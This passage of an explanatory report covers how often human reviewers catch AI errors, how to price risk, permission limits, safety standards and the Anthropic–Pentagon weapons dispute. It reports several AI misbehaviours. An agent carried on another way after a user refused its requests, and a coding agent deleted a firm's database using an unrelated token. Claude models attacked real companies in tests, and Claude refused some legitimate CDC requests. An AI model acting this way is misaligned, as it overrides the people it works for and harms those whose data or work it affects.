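|---|---|---|---|
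| 5% | 80% | 1% | 25 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.08% | 5,000 |

In this example, a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, but the number of errors that get past the reviewer only halves. At the lowest error rate, review removes a fifth of the errors.

Reviewers can also change correct results to wrong ones. If f is the share of correct results that a reviewer spoils, review adds errors at a rate of (1 − e) × f. A reviewer who spoils one correct result in 200 does little harm when 5% of results are wrong. Under the conditions in the last row of the table, the same reviewer would raise the final error rate to about 0.58%, nearly six times the rate without review.

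Reviewers will probably pay less attention as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people watching for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Checking less can also be a sensible choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which checking every line of a financial brief took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher. It was a language model, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but the same calculation applies to anyone whose time is limited.

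### How readily people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

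To find out whether people would notice a bad request, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

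The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default. Even so, the figure is strikingly low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email and travel tasks. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

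One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the seven unnecessary ones. In a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest, and participants approved 46%. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. This group blocked the fewest unnecessary actions, although the rules were meant to give users more control.

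Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. A participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant proposed, and no real money or data was at stake. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

Approval requests often omit what a user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code the script contains.

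Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a software practitioner who refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### How often reviewers find mistakes in finished work

People can spend more time reviewing finished work than considering a permission request. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew those checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent.

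Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often worked with agents did no better than those who rarely did.

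A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its automatic checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. The success rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw the results of their first three tasks, although practice could explain some of the increase.

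Doctors do not seem to be much better at finding planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients. The table shows how each catch rate would change an error rate of 5%.

| Reviewers | Share caught | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
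| Reviewer in the earlier example | 80% | 1.0% |
| People approving each action (Yan) | 60% | 2.0% |
| Programmers checking code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | 3.0% |
| Physicians checking messages (Biro and colleagues) | 25–33% | 3.3–3.8% |
| Testers approving commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 4.3% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to support a ranking of professions. Researchers also chose or planted all of these errors, and reviewers might notice a particular system's errors more or less easily than these. Still, an operator who assumes without measuring that reviewers will catch 80% of errors may be expecting far too much.

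### Automation bias

Reviewers may also do worse than they would without the AI because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. An employee who accepts €139 for a €189 hotel bill makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a duplicate receipt because the agent raised no warning makes an error of omission.

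The effect predates language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews checked their instruments less when they had an automated aid.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were affected less, with figures of 82% and 46%.

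The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

This bias can cancel out some of the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, while wrong advice made them less accurate than at baseline. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong.

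### When people and AI do better together

Despite these problems, AI has improved people's work in some trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed difficult cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for the rest. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements to win a case the debtor has not contested. With an assistant that cited the relevant documents, their accuracy rose by about five percentage points and they took over 25% less time.

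Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. In a separate diagnosis trial with 50 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

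These trials compare people who had AI with people who did not, so even a large improvement in them leaves open whether the assisted person does worse than the model alone. The person and model together outperform either alone only if the person catches the model's errors without overruling too many of its right answers.

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human review added little to the automated check. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116, well below their 13.6% overall, so the commands that the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to spot.

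People can remove more errors when they also review cases the software hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, which removes 64% of the detectable errors. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 to 21 states or territories to the target error rate, depending on how well reviewers corrected the flagged errors. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to between 24 and 27. These results depend on the assumed catch rates, which real reviewers may not achieve.

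The design of a review affects how many errors it catches. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations can make overreliance worse, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. The assistant for court cases may have worked well because a reviewer can quickly look up a cited document. An expense agent could similarly show the photo of the hotel bill next to the amount it read.

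People may also pay more attention when they have fewer and more important decisions to review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual requests, though this may be partly because plans need changes more often. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven. A developer who examines one planned database change is more likely to notice a mistake than one who has just approved fifty routine commands.

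## How does an expected error rate decide whether a system may be used?

Whether an organisation should use a system depends on its expected error rate and also on how much harm each error does, whether anyone notices it in time, whether anyone can undo it, how often the system runs, and how well people would do the work without it. One mistake in a thousand matters little when a system suggests restaurants but a great deal when it handles payments.

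### Risk as a list of things that can go wrong

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, base a risk analysis on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answers form a list in which each line gives a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. For an agent that issues refunds, the list might begin like this (the figures are invented).

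| Scenario | Chance per task | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is a few dollars too high | 1% | $5 |
| The refund goes to the wrong customer | 0.1% | $500 |
| The agent deletes the payment records | One in a million | $1,000,000 |

Multiplying each probability by its loss gives 5 cents, 50 cents and $1, for an expected loss of $1.55 per task. Small overpayments make up about nine tenths of the errors but only 3% of the expected loss. A model that made half as many of them would cut the error rate by almost half but the expected loss by less than 2%.

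Many engineers define risk as this expected value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents that definition alongside Kaplan and Garrick's. Kaplan and Garrick find the expected value misleading because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever probability times loss is the same for both. They prefer a curve that shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. For this agent, the chance of losing at least $5 on a task is about 1.1%, and the chance of losing at least $500 is about 0.1%. Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick as the source for their safety score, although that score is itself an expected value, the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity.

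No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an American reactor safety study said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the evidence, including the fact that no such event has happened yet.

### When does review pay?

For one kind of error, the calculation is short. Let p be the error rate, L the loss per error, c the cost of reviewing one task, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Review pays when:

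p × d × L > c

The expected loss after review is p × (1 − d) × L. The examples below use a review that costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss without review | Saved by review | Expected loss after review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.10 | No |
| 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $200 | Yes |

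When an error costs $500, review breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. That break-even point depends just as much on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Dissanayake and colleagues measured a catch rate of 39% among programmers. With that catch rate, review would save $1.95 per task at an error rate of 1%, slightly less than the review costs.

When an error costs a million dollars, a $2 review is clearly worth it, but the system may still be too risky to use. Even after review, each task carries an expected loss of $200. Over 1,000 reviewed tasks, the firm would have an 18% chance of losing a million dollars at least once.

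Whether $200 is too much depends on the alternative. Suppose a clerk would do the same task for $6 and make the million-dollar mistake once in 10,000 tasks. The clerk would cost an average of $106 per task, compared with $202 for the system and its reviewer, so the firm should keep the clerk. If each error costs $500 instead, the system could be cheaper. A clerk who costs $6 and errs on 2% of tasks costs an average of $16 per task, while a system that errs on 1% costs $3 with review, plus whatever it costs to run.

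An operator who counts only its own losses will underestimate L. When the booking agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, the stranger bore the loss rather than the user or the software company. Courts sometimes make the operator pay for such losses. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

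### Acting only above a confidence threshold

An operator can also let the agent act alone when its confidence is high and pass the other tasks to a person. If the agent's stated confidence s is accurate, acting has an expected loss of (1 − s) × L. If a person can do the task without error at a cost of h, the agent should act only when:

s > 1 − h / L

If a handover costs $5, the threshold is 90% when an error costs $50, 99% when it costs $500, and 99.9995% when it costs $1 million.

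The formula requires good calibration. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that lets a coding agent block changes to a program whenever it reports more than 85% confidence that it has found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90%, it will block dozens of sound changes. The team could fix this by measuring how often the agent is right at each level of stated confidence and moving the threshold.

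Poor discrimination is harder to fix. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the operator lets it act unattended on the 700 in which it is most confident. If its confidence is unrelated to its success, those 700 will include about 70 errors, and the error rate will still be 10%. If its confidence separates right from wrong results well, perhaps only seven errors will get through, a rate of 1%. The operator needs only the ranking for this, so the agent's confidence percentages could be wrong. But no agent on Princeton's tracker scored above 0.75 for discrimination, where 1 is perfect.

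Very high thresholds are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 600,000 tasks without an error to show that results above the 99.9995% threshold were as dependable as the agent reported. The operator also needs the confidence figure before the action takes effect. Princeton's testers asked for it after the agent had finished, which would be too late for a refund unless the software held the payment until the agent had answered.

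### Permission limits and undo functions

An operator can often reduce the severity of errors more easily than their number. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that may not issue refunds above $500 without a supervisor. The agent may misjudge claims as often as before, but one mistaken refund can't cost more than $500. A daily limit of $5,000 on all refunds would also cap the loss if a faulty update made the agent repeat the same mistake thousands of times. These limits work at any error rate, so they are especially useful when the rate is unknown.

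The software that carries out an agent's actions has to enforce the limits on them, because an instruction in a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely. The limits also have to cover every account and password the agent can reach. For example, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token from a file unrelated to its job.

An undo function reduces the cost of errors that someone notices in time. If people notice a share w of errors before the harm becomes permanent, and undoing one costs k, then:

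average loss per error = w × k + (1 − w) × L

Suppose a wrong refund costs $500, but staff notice 70% of wrong refunds in time to reverse them for $5 each. The average loss per error falls to $153.50. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss per task falls from $5 to about $1.54, although the agent is wrong just as often. Reviewing every task for $2 would no longer pay for itself, because it would save only $1.23 per task.

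Because the undo function has a fixed cost, whether it is worth building depends on the number of tasks. If it cost $20,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 5,800 tasks. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls such functions "especially critical" where no person checks an agent's work first. Undo functions do little for errors that people overlook, such as an underpaid hotel claim, and nothing for a private message that a stranger has already read.

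### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. Under European rules for large aircraft, the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour (Sofema Aviation Services, 2024). The corresponding phrase, "extremely improbable", means that nobody expects the failure during the working life of all aircraft of one type, according to another guide from Sofema Aviation Services (2024).

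The target applies to each way the aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains where it came from. In the 1970s, aircraft had about four accidents per million flight hours, and engineers attributed roughly a tenth of these, or four per ten million hours, to aircraft systems. Regulators aimed for fewer than one per ten million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so they set the limit for each condition at one in a billion flight hours.

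Besides using an expected failure rate, aircraft engineers assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft to fly and land safely anyway. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, sets out this principle. PocketOS's hosting arrangement would not have met this standard, because one command removed both the live database and the volume's backups.

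Factories and chemical plants use the safety integrity levels (SILs) of the international standard IEC 61508 for safety functions, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. The standard has two scales, one for functions that a plant needs at most once a year and one for those it needs more often. Tables from two equipment makers, PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, give the same ranges.

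| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

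Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below one in 100,000. On the first scale, a function reaches SIL 4 once its failure probability is below one in 10,000, and one in 100,000 is the bottom of the SIL 4 range.

The standard needs to measure failures both per attempt and over time. Suppose a refund agent has a spending limit that fails to stop a bad payment once in 10,000 attempts. If the agent attempts one bad payment a year, the limit will fail about once in 10,000 years. If the agent handles 20,000 requests a day and attempts a bad payment on 1% of them, the limit will fail about every 50 days.

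Meeting the numerical range is not enough to earn a SIL. ABB, another equipment maker, notes that engineers must also examine how the safety system is built and how well its design guards against systematic faults. The Princeton researchers want NIST, the American standards agency, to similarly link reliability requirements for agents to their uses. Even 99.999% reliability, the top of their suggested range for high-stakes work without human review, would mean a failure every five days on average at 20,000 tasks a day, so deciding whether it is enough also requires knowing the number of tasks and the loss per failure.

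Aviation regulators don't require a numerical failure rate when nobody can estimate one. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probability of certain failures in cabin safety equipment, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. Requests to a prompted system vary at least as much, so requirements such as spending limits and undo functions make more sense than a target error rate that no test could confirm.

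### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but the Act sets no numerical target. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used.

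According to the Act's explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, what counts as appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This lets one rule cover very different products and become stricter as technology improves. But the provider of a hiring tool that is right 95% of the time can't tell from the article whether 95% is enough. If every available tool is poor, knowing the state of the art does little to help decide whether anyone should use one. A declared accuracy figure also omits what a buyer most needs to know about the two office assistants, since the figure would be 90% for both.

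None of Article 15's duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. This was partly because the technical standards that will explain how to comply were delayed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to start the duties only once it confirmed that standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

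Systems already on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A prompted system's exemption may therefore depend on whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Some other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices. Organisations that provide or use AI must take steps to help their staff understand it, although the law does not require a particular level of understanding. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where countries have set up those authorities.

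### Better than people, or good enough?

One possible standard is that a system must do better than the people who do the work now. Kaplan and Garrick's account supports comparing alternatives. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. An office that rejects a system with a 1% error rate and keeps clerks with a 2% rate will make twice as many errors.

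However, by the same account, making fewer errors than the clerks is not enough. Kaplan and Garrick add that a risk is unacceptable if another option offers the same benefit with less risk, or if someone could reduce the risk at small cost. The alternatives to an unattended agent include the agent with a spending limit, a clerk who uses the agent, and a conventional program. Comparing error rates can also mislead, because a single model can make the same mistake for every customer, while a hundred clerks will seldom make the same mistake on the same day.

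Supporters of a fixed standard can point to rules that hold regardless of how well people follow them. An AI agent that opens accounts without checking the caller's identity is unsafe even if human staff skip the check more often. Rabanser and colleagues also treat safety as a hard constraint that good scores on other measures can't offset. The drawback of a fixed standard is that it may keep out a system that would have prevented harm.

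Aviation regulators combined the two approaches. Their target is now absolute, but they set it by requiring an improvement on the accident record of existing aircraft. An office could do the same by measuring its clerks' errors and requiring a system to make no more than a quarter as many.

### Average loss or worst case?

Suppose one agent loses $100 on one task in a hundred, and another loses a million dollars on one task in a million. Both have an expected loss of $1 per task. Over 10,000 tasks a year, the first will cost about $10,000, which a firm can budget for. The second will probably cost nothing, but it has a 1% chance of losing a million dollars. A small firm might not survive that loss, but an insurer covering thousands of such firms could treat the two agents almost alike.

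Judging a system by its worst case is also difficult, because almost any system could in theory do terrible harm. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst accident that is physically possible from the worst credible one, which people can reasonably believe might happen. The second is more useful for decisions, but people may disagree about what is credible. PocketOS, for example, might have dismissed the idea that an agent doing a routine job would delete the company's live database, as one did in April 2026.

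An agent's permissions are a better guide than intuition to which accidents are credible. If the agent can reach a password that allows it to delete the database, deletion should count as a credible accident. Once permission limits have removed the losses the organisation could not survive, average loss is a reasonable way to compare the remaining options.

### Wait for better evidence, or begin small?

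When nobody has measured the error rate well, some organisations will want to wait and others to start with a limited trial. Kaplan and Garrick argue that unlisted scenarios are not in themselves a reason to reject a technology, because every alternative has them too, including doing nothing. But if an office has twenty years' experience of its clerks' mistakes and only three weeks' experience of an agent's, then by their method it should assign a higher probability to the "other" line, which covers unlisted scenarios, for the agent than for the clerks.

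A small trial can supply some of the missing evidence while limiting the harm. If an agent handles 300 refunds of up to $50 each, it can lose at most $15,000 on them, even if it gets every one wrong. Reviewing all 300 at $2 each would cost $600. If the true error rate were 1%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would have a 91% chance of finding at least one. Early review can therefore be worth paying for even when it costs more than the errors it prevents.

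The operator could then raise the refund limit as the evidence improves. Suppose the firm accepts an expected loss of up to $1.50 per task. After 300 tasks without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the firm could allow refunds of up to $150. After 3,000 tasks without an error, the rate could be as high as about 0.1%, so the firm could allow refunds of up to $1,500. This works only if large refunds are as easy to judge as small ones and the firm checked the tasks thoroughly enough to find any errors. The firm would also have to restart the count after changing the model or prompt.

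The case for waiting is stronger when nobody can limit how much harm an error does. A limited trial of a medical chatbot would expose fewer patients, but a wrong answer could harm each of them as much as in full use. The Princeton researchers recommend that agents meet minimum reliability scores in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they take actions with real consequences. They would set higher minimums for a chatbot that handles customers' money than for an internal research assistant.

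## Where has unreliability kept these systems out, and where has it been accepted?

Few organisations have the figures to calculate expected losses, but many have already had to decide where to allow prompted systems. Government agencies have advised against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the military excluded the company as a supplier. But Utah has allowed an AI system to prescribe acne treatments, and some companies let agents change live software without a person's approval.

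### Safety decisions in industrial plants

Power stations, dams and water treatment works run on operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes. A wrong output there can open a valve or stop a turbine. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), published joint advice on adding AI to such plants. They wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about preventing physical harm to people and property.

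The agencies expected that a model might make a bad decision when acting alone, or mislead a human operator by inventing a plausible but false answer. They gave no failure rate for either error, so their advice rests on judgement about what such errors could do. A low measured rate might not have changed their advice, because a safety level also requires evidence about a system's design, and the agencies say an AI system's decisions are hard to trace or explain.

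To show where AI might fit, the agencies use the Purdue Model, which divides a plant's computers into layers by how close they are to the machinery.

| Level | What it contains | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers that run one process automatically | Small predictive models that detect unusual readings |
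| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process or production line | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Predictive models that forecast maintenance or advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve office work or analyse data from the plant |

At the lower levels, a predictive model might use a pump's temperature and vibration to estimate the chance that the pump will soon fail. Engineers can later compare that forecast with what happened. On the business network, a language model might turn a month of readings into a report. If it gets a number wrong, a manager may order the wrong part, but the error won't directly move a valve. The table describes typical uses and does not itself ban language models from the lower levels. The agencies' firm advice is about safety decisions made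 by any computer.

Several of their conditions would limit the harm from an error. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Operators should therefore keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear.

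The agencies also work through a fictional case of a company considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets numerical targets for the benefits, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". A numerical limit would be more informative, since false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when failures are uncommon. The only risk named in the example is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could cost much more.

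### Starting agents on low-risk work

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies gave similar advice about AI agents in any organisation. They recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggested asking first whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped, which may be safer than automating it.

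The agencies expect errors that nobody can list in advance. They warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that an agent may achieve its goal in a harmful way. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies support these warnings with scenarios instead of measured error rates, partly because they do not trust the available measurements. They say existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions.

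Their main condition is that organisations should give an agent limited access at first, extend it as evidence of reliability accumulates, and withdraw it after failures. A person should approve any action where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data outside the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

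Requiring approval for individual actions, rather than whole tasks, matters because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk step. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job in a test environment. An office that approved jobs by their descriptions would probably have let it proceed. Requiring approval for deletions could have stopped it, but only if the hosting company's software enforced the requirement and the person asked for approval refused, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment seldom did.

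This guidance is not binding, and organisations already use agents more widely than it advises. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27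 February to accept the new term.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

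Anthropic based this claim on its training and testing of Claude and on how serious a mistake could be. Amodei's statement gives no error rate for choosing targets, no comparison with soldiers' mistakes, and no level of reliability that would be enough. Some published evidence gives reason for caution, though it doesn't come from weapons tests. In the simulated Taiwan crisis, models gave different advice from run to run, and in Anthropic's later security tests, Claude models attacked real companies after treating them as part of an exercise. A weapon that made a similar mistake could kill people before anyone corrected it.

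The Pentagon holds that the law, not a supplier's contract, should set the limits on military use. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Fox News reports that the US military has said people make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the Iran conflict. That statement describes its practice in one conflict, and a contract for all lawful uses would let the Pentagon change that practice within the law.

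The Pentagon also has a reliability argument, since a model that refuses a legitimate request during an operation has failed too. An appeals court majority later raised a similar concern, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Unwanted refusals do happen. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

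It is less clear that Anthropic could cause such a failure during an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The appeals court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

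Both sides have used unpredictability to support their case. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They suggested that this helped justify the government's distrust. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other such model. Unpredictability alone is therefore a reason to be careful with every supplier's model, including whichever one replaces Claude.

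### Who should decide whether a weapon is reliable enough?

Some of the Pentagon's supporters object to Anthropic's role more than to its assessment of the technology. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company can decline the government's business but should not expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. The argument is stronger once a military depends on a product. The Pentagon gave its departments up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's models, so it could not have switched suppliers quickly during a crisis.

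Anthropic's supporters can reply that a manufacturer should not sell a product for a use in which a known defect may kill people. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers, and he offered to help it switch. By this account, the restriction was a condition of sale that the buyer could reject. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael described something closer to a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

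Neither party has all the information needed for the decision. Anthropic knows most about how its models fail in tests, while the Pentagon knows more about the conditions in which it would use a weapon and the consequences of hitting a wrong target or of lacking such a weapon when an enemy has one. Testing gave them a partial way to combine this knowledge. Before each new Claude model went into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behavior with people's responses, without Anthropic's supervision. Both sides would have learned more from the results of such tests on target selection than from their general statements about reliability.

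Another criticism is that an objection based on reliability lapses as systems improve. Amodei's claim is open to this because he limited it to "today". His objection to mass surveillance, however, rests mainly on civil liberties, which a more accurate system might threaten even more. If Anthropic's real concern about weapons is also moral, the reliability argument will no longer support it once models improve enough.

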